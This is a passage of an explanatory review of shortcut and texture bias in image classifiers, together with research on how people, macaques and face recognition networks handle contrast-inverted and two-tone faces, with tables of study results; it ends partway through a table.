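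| Texture matches class | Information (bits) | Accuracy, textures as in training | Accuracy in conflict | Texture answers in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.32 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

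As the texture became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on the ordinary test and fell on pictures whose texture and object conflicted. The fall was steepest between 75% and 100% reliability. A quarter of the training pictures still contradict the texture rule at 75%. When none do, the object and the texture fit the labels equally well, and the classifier can learn whichever is easier.

The last row separates the effect of poor image quality from that of an unreliable cue. Degrading the pictures did not protect the classifiers from the shortcut, because the texture still predicted the class perfectly. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, classifiers trained on degraded pictures recognised only 12.9% of the objects, compared with 65.9% for those trained with textures that matched by chance. Lower accuracy in training does not explain the difference either. Two classifiers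 using features from the same vision transformer, one trained with 50% matching and the other on degraded pictures, both scored about 89% on the ordinary test. When the texture conflicted with the object, they scored 72.5% and 3.7% respectively.

Park and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on four shapes and four textures, using several curricula. Some curricula began with silhouettes, masks or edges, one began with a mixture of structural images, and another began with randomly assigned textures. After normal training with a highly predictive texture, a small CNN classified 5.6% of conflict pictures correctly and gave the texture answer on 87.9%. When training started with random textures, it classified 81.2% correctly and gave the texture answer on 10.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. A small transformer classified 3.8% of conflict pictures correctly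 after normal training and 64.3% when it started with the structural mixture.

Early training also had a lasting effect in an experiment with textured digits. Each network trained first on data in which the texture matched the digit at a set rate, and then for one pass through data in which texture was highly predictive. When tested on images whose texture and digit conflicted, a small CNN scored 63.3% if the texture had matched 25% of the time in the first stage, and 12.5% if it had matched 75%.

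The evidence that early training matters is weaker for photographs. CNNs trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 30.5% on conflict tests when the texture had matched only by chance in training, and 8.8% when it had matched 75% of the time. After one more pass through the data, now with a reliable texture, the score of the first group fell to 4.7%. After 48 passes, every network scored zero. The results in the table cannot show whether early training matters, because the representations were complete before the textures appeared. The experiments are strong evidence that a cue's reliability matters, but weaker evidence that it matters most at the start of training.

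### Visible features that people do not learn

People respond to planted cues quite differently. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught participants to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments that formed an overall shape. Participants could identify the category from either the overall shape or a second feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Each experiment had 25 participants.

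Test figures had both shape and a second feature, only one of the two, or both in conflict. In the experiments where the second feature was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people did well whenever the shape was informative. When only the second feature was informative, they scored between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better with the second feature than with shape.

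Malhotra and colleagues then changed the training figures so that shape predicted the category in only 80% of them, while the second feature always predicted it. The network switched almost entirely to the second feature. People still scored at chance when tested on the second feature in the same three experiments. Whole-figure colour was the exception. When both features were fully reliable, 12 participants relied on shape and 13 on colour, and when shape was less reliable, only 7 relied on shape.

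Competition from shape explains only part of this failure. When Malhotra and colleagues scrambled the segments so that shape was no longer informative, people learned whole-figure colour almost perfectly (98.7%) and patch size moderately well (52.4%). They remained at chance for segment colour and patch location, both of which the network learned.

In a final experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told participants which feature to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. After 300 training trials, participants still performed at chance when the feature was segment colour or patch location. "Blindness" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the effect. People who know what to look for can still fail because they have to find the right patch or segment and remember which value goes with which category. A network has no comparable memory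 limit and can go through its training images many times. Longer practice might help, and the researchers do not claim that people could never learn.

These results cast doubt on the idea that human-like training data would produce human-like vision. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and even froze 49 of its 50 layers. The network still relied on the more predictive feature when shape was less reliable. People kept preferring shape even when the task penalised it, whereas the network's preference depended on the task it was trained on next.

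### Cropping, blurring and recolouring photographs

The reasoning behind planted cues also applies to augmentation, the routine alterations that engineers make to training photographs. The standard method trains the network on a random rectangular crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Hermann and colleagues, in the 2019 paper on texture bias, suspected that these crops often remove part of an object's outline but leave its texture, which makes shape less predictive. Using centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

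They then went back to random crops and altered half of the training pictures. Each row below adds one change to those above it, and the last column is accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
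| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias more than tripled, reflecting more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers. The first two changes did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, but the later ones reduced it by up to 5.5 points. Some other alterations had little effect on shape bias. Rotating pictures by quarter turns left it at 19.4%, and erasing part of each picture raised it only to 21.4%.

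A more direct approach is to penalise a network for encoding texture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) attached a second classifier to a ResNet-50 to identify whether each training picture was clean, blurred, speckled or recoloured, and trained the main network to make this harder. It combined this penalty with a final stage that compares parts of the image with learned examples. On conflict pictures, texture answers fell from 55.1% to 29.7% and shape answers rose from 19.1% to 29.8%. Accuracy on clean photographs of ten classes fell by 0.9 points.

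The penalty alone reduced texture answers to 48.2%, but shape answers stayed at 19.1%, so the network was no better at naming shapes. The penalty treats blur, speckle and colour change as "texture", not fur or brickwork. Hermann and colleagues found that such alterations raise shape bias without any penalty, so some of the full system's gain may come from training on altered pictures.

### Pictures that sharpen during training

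Newborns have blurred vision, with weak contrast and little colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) imitates how vision develops from this state, using measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. Early in training, the program blurs the images, mutes their colours and removes spatial frequency components whose contrast is below a threshold. These restrictions ease as training proceeds. In the main version, each pass through the images represents two months of life. All tests used sharp images.

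On 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the diet tuned for accuracy raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. Lu and colleagues chose these settings partly for their shape bias, so the scores partly reflect that tuning, but the balanced version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

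The development of contrast sensitivity contributed most to the shape bias. In a comparison on the balanced version, the full diet gave a shape bias of 85%, contrast development alone 73%, and acuity development alone 41%. Acuity and colour together reached 44%, so maturing colour vision added little to this measure. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong contrasts mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture. The network also gave fewer shape answers when they shuffled the simulated ages, so that it received the same range of restrictions in random order.

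These findings seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' result that degraded pictures do not prevent shortcuts. Both results can hold if degradation helps only when it weakens the shortcut more than the intended cue. Removing weak contrasts removes much natural texture but leaves outlines, whereas Park's degraded pictures kept a texture that always predicted the correct answer. Later training may also explain why the benefit lasted in Lu's networks but not in Park's. Lu's networks later trained on sharp but ordinary photographs, in which texture is an imperfect guide, while Park's trained on pictures in which it was highly reliable.

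A separate test used scenes arranged to form a large abstract shape. The version tuned for shape identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. The changed training data therefore improved the use of global shape, though the network still missed most of the hidden shapes.

### Tasks that depend on the arrangement of parts

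Another way to change what a network learns is to train it on a task that local detail cannot solve. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) made patterns of four handwritten letters on a 25-cell grid. Patterns in the local task had different letters in the same positions, while those in the arrangement task had the same four letters in different positions. The network was given a rotated or shrunken pattern and had to pick its match from four candidates, all showing patterns it had not trained on.

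With the total number of training images held constant, networks trained on only four arrangements did poorly, but accuracy rose quickly to its peak as the number of arrangements grew towards 20. Replacing the letters with new ones did not reduce performance on the arrangement task. When letters and positions both identified the pattern in training, networks later did much better with positions alone than with letters alone. Vision transformers were more strongly biased towards arrangement than CNNs were.

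Jang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 70 to 350 people and tested them on computer-generated faces. Some of these faces differed in the size and shape of the eyes and mouth, others in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The networks were better at telling apart the faces that differed in position. Networks trained on ImageNet objects showed no such advantage, so the advantage did not arise simply because changes in position were easier to see. The test used only a few faces. It also compared one kind of geometry with another, so it does not show how much a face network relies on geometry compared with skin.

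### Whether more shape bias brings more robustness

Several methods raise shape bias and robustness together. Training on stylised images did so in 2018, and Lu and colleagues report that their training diet also makes networks more resistant to image corruptions and deliberate attacks. But each method changes the training images in many ways at once, so the added robustness may come from the variety of the images rather than from shape bias.

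Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias itself makes networks more robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, either alone or with added stylised photographs or edge maps (line drawings extracted by another network). On 400 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the network trained only on ordinary photographs gave 63 shape answers, compared with 144 for the one with stylised photographs and 155 for the one with edge maps. If shape bias produced robustness, the edge-map network should have handled noise, blur and simulated weather at least as well as the stylised one. However, adding stylised photographs improved robustness considerably, while adding edge maps gave no consistent benefit.

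Mummadi and colleagues also painted styles onto the edge maps and blended the result with the original photographs, which restored the natural texture. Of all their training sets, this one produced the most robust networks, but it strongly reduced shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Their networks were small, but because they changed the training data directly, their evidence is stronger than a correlation across networks that differ in size and data.

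Hermann and colleagues' augmentation results fit this conclusion. Adding colour distortion and blur raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 29.0%. The later changes raised shape bias from 30.7% to 62.2% but added only 1.5 points to sketch accuracy, although using shape should help a model recognise sketches.

Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and shift values in its normalisation layers. Retraining on stylised pictures raised shape bias considerably, and retraining on corrupted pictures did the same for robustness. The filters had not changed, so the original network must already have encoded both shape and features that survive corruption, but given them little weight.

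## How people and monkeys see contrast-inverted faces

People read contrast-inverted traffic signs almost as well as ordinary ones but have much more trouble with faces. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since at least 1970. Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, showed five people greyscale negatives of celebrities, then the ordinary photographs. Of the celebrities they recognised in the ordinary photographs, participants had named only 54% from the negatives. Sormaz, Andrews and Young (2013), in *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations*, found rates of 44% to 48% in three other groups.

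Contrast-inverted faces are harder to recognise because their lightness is reversed. Sormaz and colleagues recount a 1996 study in which Kemp and colleagues reversed lightness and hue separately. Faces were harder to recognise when only lightness was reversed, but not when only hue was reversed, even though this turned the skin bluish-green.

Contrast inversion impairs recognition less for most other objects than for faces. Nederhouser and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the impairment is unique to faces, and other experiments that Sormaz and colleagues cite also found a larger impairment for faces. Some comparisons exaggerate the difference because the tasks are not equally hard. Reading a traffic sign means choosing among designs that look quite different, whereas naming a face means picking one person from many whose features have the same layout.

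Researchers have proposed three explanations for why contrast-inverted faces are hard to recognize. Contrast inversion may disturb the shading that reveals a face's three-dimensional shape, make the skin and hair look unnaturally pigmented, or reverse the light-dark relations around the eyes that the brain expects in every face.

### Disturbed shading

The brain estimates depth partly from shading, assuming that light comes from above, and a negative violates this assumption. Kemp and colleagues favoured this explanation because lightness carries information about shape and hue does not. However, their result fits any explanation based on lightness.

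Asher, Hibbard and Webb (2025), in *Perceived intrinsic 3D shape of faces is robust to changes in lighting*, measured the 3D shape people see in the negative of a face image. Each of 15 participants viewed one of two computer-generated faces. A small ellipse with a line standing on it appeared at 188 places on the face in turn, and the participant rotated it until it seemed to lie flat on the skin with the line pointing straight out. A program combined these settings into a map of perceived depth. The map's correlation with the true depth was 0.74 for the negative and 0.82 for the ordinary picture, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

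The experiment makes it unlikely that faces lose their perceived shape in a negative, but it could have missed a modest distortion. Asher and colleagues estimated that 15 participants were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.26 in the correlation. The participants also did not have to recognise anyone.

Accurate shape information is not enough for good face recognition. Liu and colleagues found in 2000 that people recognise faces poorly when the three-dimensional information is intact but the pigmentation is missing. Gilad and colleagues similarly note that stone busts are hard to recognise, even though their plain surfaces are ideal for judging shape from shading.

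### Unnatural pigmentation

Bruce and Langton suggested in 1994 that faces in photographic negatives are hard to recognise because light skin turns dark and dark hair turns light. Other findings support a large role for pigmentation. When Burton and colleagues averaged many photographs of one person and fitted the resulting pattern of light and dark to an average face shape, most of the faces were still recognisable. White found in 2001 that contrast inversion disturbs the perception of facial expressions much less than the perception of identity. Sormaz and colleagues explain that expressions depend more on the outlines of the features, which contrast inversion leaves in place.

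Gilad and colleagues object that reversing hue also gives skin an unnatural bluish-green colour, yet did little harm to recognition. This counts against the idea that any strange skin colour disrupts recognition. It is weaker evidence about the pattern of lightness, because changing only the hue leaves the eyebrows darker than the skin.

### Light-dark relations around the eyes

The eye region of a face is normally darker than the forehead and cheeks. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* (Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the left eye region with the left cheek in 700 everyday photographs, 100 from each of seven ethnic origins. The eye region was darker in all but a small minority.

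Lighting changes the size of the brightness difference between the eye region and the cheeks, but rarely its direction. If a cheek has a pixel value of 0.6 and the eye region 0.3, halving the brightness gives 0.3 and 0.15, so the eye region is still darker. Contrast inversion gives 0.4 and 0.7, so the eye region becomes lighter than the cheek. Gilad and colleagues propose that the brain learns such stable relations and builds them into its representation of faces, so that a face that violates them is hard to match to memory.

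To test this, they made faces that were negative everywhere except around the eyes. They started with 24 greyscale photographs of celebrities, scaled to the same distance between the pupils. The restored region was shaped roughly like a pair of spectacles and ran from the top of the eyebrows to the lower edge of the eyes. Before combining the positive and negative versions, they adjusted each photograph so that the skin was mid-grey. Contrast inversion leaves mid-grey unchanged, so the restored eyes were still darker than the skin around them. They also blended the border of the restored region to hide the join.

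Three groups of five people each saw one kind of picture. The scores are percentages of the celebrities that the participants recognised in ordinary photographs:

| Picture | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Full negative | 54.4% |
| Normal eyes on a blank silhouette of the head | 13.4% |
| Negative with normal eyes | 92.3% |

Restoring a small part of the face therefore removed most of the loss, though the shading and pigmentation were still wrong nearly everywhere else. The eyes alone cannot account for this. If the eyes and the full negative gave independent chances of recognising a face, having both would give

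$$1 - (1 - 0.134)(1 - 0.544) \approx 0.60$$

or about 60%, well below the 92% that participants achieved. Normal eyes seem to help people use information in the rest of the face that they could not use before.

A second experiment showed every version of the pictures to the same ten people. Gilad and colleagues counted only faces that a participant failed to recognise in the full negative but recognised in the ordinary photograph. Participants recognised about 70% of these from the negative with normal eyes, and about 27% from the eyes on a silhouette. Everyone saw the pictures in the same order, with the part-negative faces after the other two versions, so repetition may have helped participants recognise them. The first experiment does not have this problem, but its groups were very small.

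Restoring normal contrast to the mouth instead of the eyes made no reliable difference. Nine other participants scored 67% with full negatives and 71% when the mouth was normal.

The proposal also fits a 1999 finding by Liu and colleagues that faces lit from below are easier to recognise in negative. Light from below can make the eye region brighter than its surroundings, and contrast inversion makes it darker again. But the faces in that experiment had no surface pattern, and contrast inversion would also have made their shading look more like that of a face lit from above. The result therefore supports the shading explanation about equally well.

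### Whose eyes, and where

Restoring the eye region does more than correct the light-dark relation with the cheeks. It also restores the pigmentation of the eyes and eyebrows, and with it information about one particular person. Sormaz and colleagues separated some of these effects in four experiments with 32 famous faces and eight participants per condition. They used a plain rectangular strip without blended edges, so that they could restore the forehead, nose or mouth in the same way. Since each experiment had new participants, the table compares each picture with the full negative and the standard restored eyes from the same experiment:

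| Picture | Recognised | Full negative | Negative with normal eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative with normal forehead | 50.6% | 43.8% | 75.7% |
| Negative with normal nose | 49.0% | 43.8% | 75.7% |
| Negative with normal mouth | 56.6% | 43.8% | 75.7% |
| Normal eyes alone | 41.9% | 47.8% | 72.4% |
| Normal eyes on a silhouette | 36.4% | 47.8% | 72.4% |
| Negative with the eye region greyed out | 34.9% | 47.8% | 72.4% |
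| Normal eyes beside the greyed-out negative | 52.9% | not tested | 71.5% |
| Negative with the person's eyes from another photograph | 71.7% | 45.5% | 81.0% |
| Negative with another person's eyes | 39.9% | 45.5% | 81.0% |

Only the eyes gave a statistically reliable benefit. The mouth may help a little, but groups of eight are too small to tell. Greying out the eye region did not help, so the benefit does not come simply from removing misleading eyes.

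The position of the eyes also mattered. Participants recognised 71% of the celebrities when the normal-contrast eyes were in their usual place in the negative face, but 53% when the eyes appeared beside it, although both images contained the same information. Sormaz and colleagues conclude that people combine the normal-contrast eyes and the negative face into a single whole.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the eye explanation, because another person's eyes brought no benefit even though they are also darker than the surrounding skin. The correct person's eyes, taken from a different photograph, worked about as well as those from the original, so the restored region did not have to match the lighting of the rest of the face. Having eyes darker than the skin is therefore not enough, and the brain must also use details of the eye region that distinguish one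 person from another.

The general relation may still matter, because the wrong eyes supply conflicting evidence about identity, which could cancel any benefit from correcting the polarity. The responses are consistent with this conflict, since participants identified the owner of the eyes only 2% of the time and recognised nobody 40% of the time. A better test would use eyes with normal polarity that carry little information about identity, such as eyes averaged over many people.

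### Horizontal structure

The light and dark parts of a face form rough horizontal bands, with dark eyebrows and eyes above lighter cheeks and a darker mouth below. Dumont, Roux-Sibilon and Goffaux (2024), in *Horizontal face information is the main gateway to the shape and surface*, tested whether contrast inversion most disrupts this horizontal structure. They filtered photographs of actors to keep mainly the structure near one of six orientations, from vertical (0°) through horizontal (90°) to 150°. Twenty-one people who knew the actors saw two photographs in quick succession and judged whether both showed the same man. The two photographs always differed, so participants could not succeed by matching identical images.

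They measured the loss of sensitivity compared with ordinary faces, on a standardised scale, and fitted a bell curve to the loss at each orientation *θ*:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = B + P\,e^{-(\theta - \mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

*B* is the loss that occurs at every orientation, *P* is the additional loss at the peak, *μ* is the orientation of the peak and *σ* is the width of the peak. For contrast inversion, the peak was at 86°, close to horizontal, with *B* = 0.53 and *P* = 1.18. The loss was therefore about 1.7 for horizontal structure, roughly three times the loss at the least affected orientations. Turning the faces upside down gave a similar peak (*P* = 1.11 at 92°) but a larger loss at every orientation (*B* = 1.20).

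The loss may peak for horizontal structure partly because people normally recognise faces best from it, so recognition had the most room to fall there. Still, the results show that contrast inversion interferes with the part of the image most useful for recognising people, and that some loss occurs at every orientation.

### Brain responses to faces

Contrast inversion also makes it harder for the brain to distinguish faces from other things. Liu-Shuang and colleagues showed people 12 greyscale photographs a second while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). Every eighth photograph contained a face, so faces appeared 1.5 times a second. The rest showed animals, plants, buildings and other objects. A brain response at the same rate as the faces indicates that the brain distinguishes them from the other pictures. Fifteen people saw the photographs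 in normal polarity and another 15 saw them all in negative. The researchers varied the contrast in 14 steps, from 0.8% to 100% of the original, by blending the photographs with grey.

| Response | Polarity | Contrast at which it emerged | Contrast at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| To faces (1.5 per second) | Normal | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| To faces (1.5 per second) | Inverted | 10.8% | 69% |
| To all pictures (12 per second) | Normal | 1.7% | 47.6% |
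| To all pictures (12 per second) | Inverted | 3.5% | 47.6% |

The brain needed about twice as much contrast to begin distinguishing contrast-inverted faces from other pictures as it did for normal faces, and about three times as much to do so at full strength. The general response to the pictures also began later, so contrast inversion has some effect on early vision. But at full contrast, inversion reduced the face response by 47% and left the general response unchanged, which suggests that most of the difficulty arises at a later stage.

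The 69% figure is less secure than the others. "Full strength" means that the response no longer differed reliably from the response to ordinary faces at full contrast, and with 15 people per group, a real difference could have gone undetected. Oddly, negatives reached this level at 69% contrast in one part of the experiment but produced only about half the normal response at 100% in another. The experiment also measured whether the brain detects a face, not whether it identifies the person.

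Gilad and colleagues scanned the brains of eight people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. They examined the right fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to objects. It responded weakly to full negatives and to eyes on a silhouette. Its response to negatives with normal eyes was statistically indistinguishable from its response to ordinary faces, in line with the recognition results.

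Yue, Nasr and colleagues (2013), in *FMRI analysis of contrast polarity processing in face-selective cortex*, used three-dimensional head models to find out which aspect of contrast inversion weakens the response of the fusiform face area. Contrast inversion reverses pigmentation (how much light the skin absorbs), shading and shiny highlights. The area responded 26% less to contrast-inverted faces, but only when all three properties were reversed together. When the heads had shading but no surface pattern, the response was much the same across a 180° range of lighting directions and was no stronger for normal polarity. These results are further evidence against shading as the only cause, but they also show that reversing pigmentation alone was not enough to weaken the response.

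Yue and colleagues also tested non-face objects with image statistics similar to those of the faces. These did not produce a comparable preference for normal polarity, so the effect on faces is not simply a reaction to smooth, shaded surfaces. In awake macaques, the corresponding brain region responded more strongly to faces with normal polarity than to contrast-inverted ones. Humans and macaques may therefore process facial contrast in similar ways, although a weaker response in a brain region does not establish how well the animal would recognise a face.

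### Cells tuned to facial contrast

Single-cell recordings show which light-dark relations matter to the macaque brain. In *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?*, Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012) recorded from 342 cells, 280 of them face-selective, in three monkeys. The monkeys saw a collage of face parts, such as the forehead, nose and eyes, each filled with a single shade of grey. The researchers varied the shades at random and left the outlines unchanged. The design has 11 parts, which make 55 pairs to compare, according to *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle*, which reused the design to examine artificial networks.

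Changing the shades alone could take half of the cells from no response to a stronger response than a real face produced. The responses depended mostly on which of two face parts was lighter. A cell might respond when the nose was lighter than the left eye, for example, and other cells sensitive to that pair generally responded to the same part being lighter. If the cells had merely detected edges, some should have responded more when the nose was lighter and others when it was darker.

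The preferred relations also matched those that face-detection software uses. Gilad and colleagues describe one such program, by Viola and Jones, which tested how well many thousands of comparisons between image regions distinguished faces from other things. The two most useful comparisons were both between the eyes and their surroundings. Detecting faces and identifying them are different tasks, but most of the cells that Ohayon and colleagues recorded were also sensitive to the geometry of facial features, which is useful for both.

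### Why polarity is informative in faces

Gilad and colleagues suggest that contrast inversion impairs object recognition less than face recognition because light-dark relations are less consistent in objects. A car's windows may be lighter or darker than its body, so a useful description of a car records that the two differ but not which is lighter. Inverting the contrast does not change that description. In a face, the same regions are almost always lighter, so a description that ignored which ones they are would discard reliable information.

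None of the three explanations accounts for the whole effect. Restoring the eyes to normal contrast helps most when they belong to the right person, and even then recognition remains slightly below normal. But the experiments consistently show that normal face perception depends on contrast polarity in people, and probably in macaques.

Poor performance on contrast-inverted faces does not by itself show that a face recognition network relies on a shortcut. The eyes are darker than the cheeks across skin tones and in nearly all natural lighting, so a network that uses this relation need not be taking a shortcut, and people who use it also fail on contrast-inverted faces. Stronger evidence would be a drop in accuracy much larger than people's on the same task, or one that remains when the eye region is restored to normal contrast.

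## Face recognition networks tested on contrast-inverted and two-tone faces

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested people and networks on the same contrast-inverted faces and found that two older CNNs lost far more accuracy than people did.

### Ten celebrities in four versions

The pictures showed ten celebrities, either in slightly blurred greyscale or as two-tone images, each in both normal and inverted contrast. Two-tone images contain only pure black and pure white, and psychologists often call them Mooney images, after Craig Mooney, who introduced them in 1957. For *Mooney face stimuli for visual perception research* (2018), Schwiedrzik, Melloni and Schurger made more than 500 Mooney images by blurring greyscale photographs, choosing a brightness threshold by eye, and turning everything above it white and everything below it black. According to *MooneyMaker* (2026), a paper on software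 for making these images, the conversion removes all texture and much of the edge information, so viewers have to combine information over large parts of the picture.

Participants saw each photograph in only one version, so nobody could recognise a two-tone picture from having seen the clearer photograph. They reported who the person was. The same pictures went to AlexNet and VGG19, a 19-layer CNN from 2014, both trained on a collection of celebrity photographs called FaceScrub. The table gives average accuracy:

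| Pictures | People | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, contrast-inverted | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, contrast-inverted | 53.1% | 18.0% |

The effect of each alteration can be expressed as percentage points lost or as the share of accuracy kept:

| Alteration | People: points lost | CNNs: points lost | People: share kept | CNNs: share kept |
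|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast inversion of blurred faces | 27.3 | 72.5 | 72% | 25% |
| Blurred to two-tone | 20.9 | 59.2 | 78% | 39% |
| Contrast inversion of two-tone faces | 23.1 | 19.5 | 70% | 48% |

People and networks were almost equally accurate on blurred faces before contrast inversion. Inversion reduced the networks' accuracy much more, whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of starting accuracy. On two-tone faces, the CNNs lost fewer percentage points than people, but only because their accuracy started at 37.5% and had little room to fall. They still lost a larger share of their starting accuracy.

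The four versions ranked in the same order of difficulty for people and networks. Both did worse on contrast-inverted blurred faces than on two-tone faces, although contrast inversion discards no information and the two-tone procedure discards most of it. The difference was 13 points for the CNNs and 6 for people. Zhao and colleagues have published the study only as a conference abstract, without margins of error or separate scores for the two networks, so the 6-point difference may be due to chance.

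### What guessing would score

The abstract also doesn't give a chance level. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2024), participants chose which of ten celebrities a picture showed. The network had one output per person, and its strongest output was taken as its answer. If Zhao and colleagues did the same, people who guessed would be right 10% of the time. Chance for the networks would also be 10% if only the outputs for the ten celebrities counted, but about 0.2% if the networks chose among all 530 people in FaceScrub.

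With chance at 10% for both people and the CNNs, subtracting it from the scores widens the gap between them. People then keep 69% of their above-chance accuracy when blurred faces are contrast-inverted, and the CNNs keep 16%. The CNNs' 18.0% accuracy on contrast-inverted two-tone faces would also be close to guessing, which would explain why it had little room to fall further.

If the networks chose among 530 people, they had a harder task than the participants, and subtracting chance would not make the comparison fair, because a short list of options also tells people what to look for. In an example from *Modeling the Effects of Language on Visual Perception with Deep Learning* (Gopal, Wood and colleagues, 2024), only 25% of people could identify the cheese in a two-tone picture unaided, but 95% chose correctly from 15 options, where guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. Restricting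 a network to its ten relevant outputs would be a simple way to give it the same list as the participants.

### A face and its own negative

AlexNet and VGG19 chose from a fixed list of people, whereas a working face matcher compares embeddings. In *Campro*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how contrast inversion affects the embeddings of FaceNet, a face recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2015. They inverted the contrast of 1,000 everyday photographs containing people, used a separate program to find and align the faces in both versions, and then used FaceNet to compute the similarity between each face and its negative.

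FaceNet almost never treated a photograph of a face and its negative as the same person. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.005, about what one would expect for two unrelated faces, whereas identical images would score 1. Only 1.6% of pairs reached the usual match threshold of 0.409.

This does not establish that the negatives' embeddings had lost the information about identity. Suppose that contrast inversion turned every embedding in the same way, by a rotation *R*. A rotation leaves the angles between embeddings unchanged:

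$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v$$

Two negatives of one person would then match just as well as two ordinary photographs, even if each photograph's embedding were at right angles to that of its negative. The real effect is unlikely to be that simple. Zhu and colleagues compared each face only with its own negative. Matching negatives with other negatives would show how much identity information survives inversion.

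The pictures were in colour, so contrast inversion also reversed the hues. This is probably not the main cause of the 1.6% score, since *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* (2024) reports that face matchers are as accurate with greyscale images as with colour, though a wrong colour may do more harm than a missing one. Everyday photographs also contain small and blurred faces, and the alignment program may have misaligned some of the contrast-inverted faces. There is no human score to compare with the 1.6%. The celebrity results are a poor substitute, because a person could probably match a photograph with its exact negative from the outline and pose alone, without recognising anyone.

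### Detecting a face and identifying one

Contrast inversion did less harm to a program that only had to detect people in the same photographs. It missed about 30% of the people it had detected in the ordinary versions. Detecting a face, like detecting a person, depends on features that all examples share, such as two dark eyes above a mouth. Identifying a face depends on how it differs from other faces, so a network can detect a face without being able to identify it.

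Contrast inversion also has different effects on face detection and face recognition in people. *Contrast-negation increases face pareidolia in natural images* (Balas, Westrick and colleagues, 2025) found that inversion makes people see more faces in pictures that contain none. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* (Webb, 2021) examines why some contrast-inverted faces are harder to recognise but easier to see.

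Networks' results on two-tone faces can look better or worse depending on the task. *Mooney Face Image Processing in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Compared to Humans* (Zeman, Leers and Op de Beeck, 2022) tested whether networks classify two-tone faces as faces. It used DeepFace, a CNN trained to recognise people, and CaffeNet, a CNN trained on objects and closely related to AlexNet.

A detection score needs a correction for false alarms, since an observer who answers "face" to everything detects every face. Zeman and colleagues matched the networks' rate of false alarms to that of people. The usual alternative is a sensitivity measure,

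$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of faces called faces, *F* is the share of other pictures called faces, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. An observer with *H* = 80% and *F* = 20% has a *d′* of about 1.7, and one who guesses has 0. The 18 people whom Schwiedrzik and colleagues tested, with pictures shown for a tenth of a second, averaged 1.78 when telling upright two-tone faces from scrambled ones. For upside-down faces the figure was 0.83.

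A pilot study by Krútilová, in *Faces from Fragments*, extended the detection test to newer systems, using 13 newly made faces so that none could have been in the training data. It included CLIP, Google's vision-language model Gemini, and two CNNs built to find faces in photographs. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each observer reported a face:

| Study | Observer | Upright faces | Upside-down faces | Other pictures |
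|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeman and colleagues | People | 85.7 | 57.3 | matched |
| | DeepFace | 62.7 | 42.3 | matched |
| | CaffeNet | 61.3 | 48.6 | matched |
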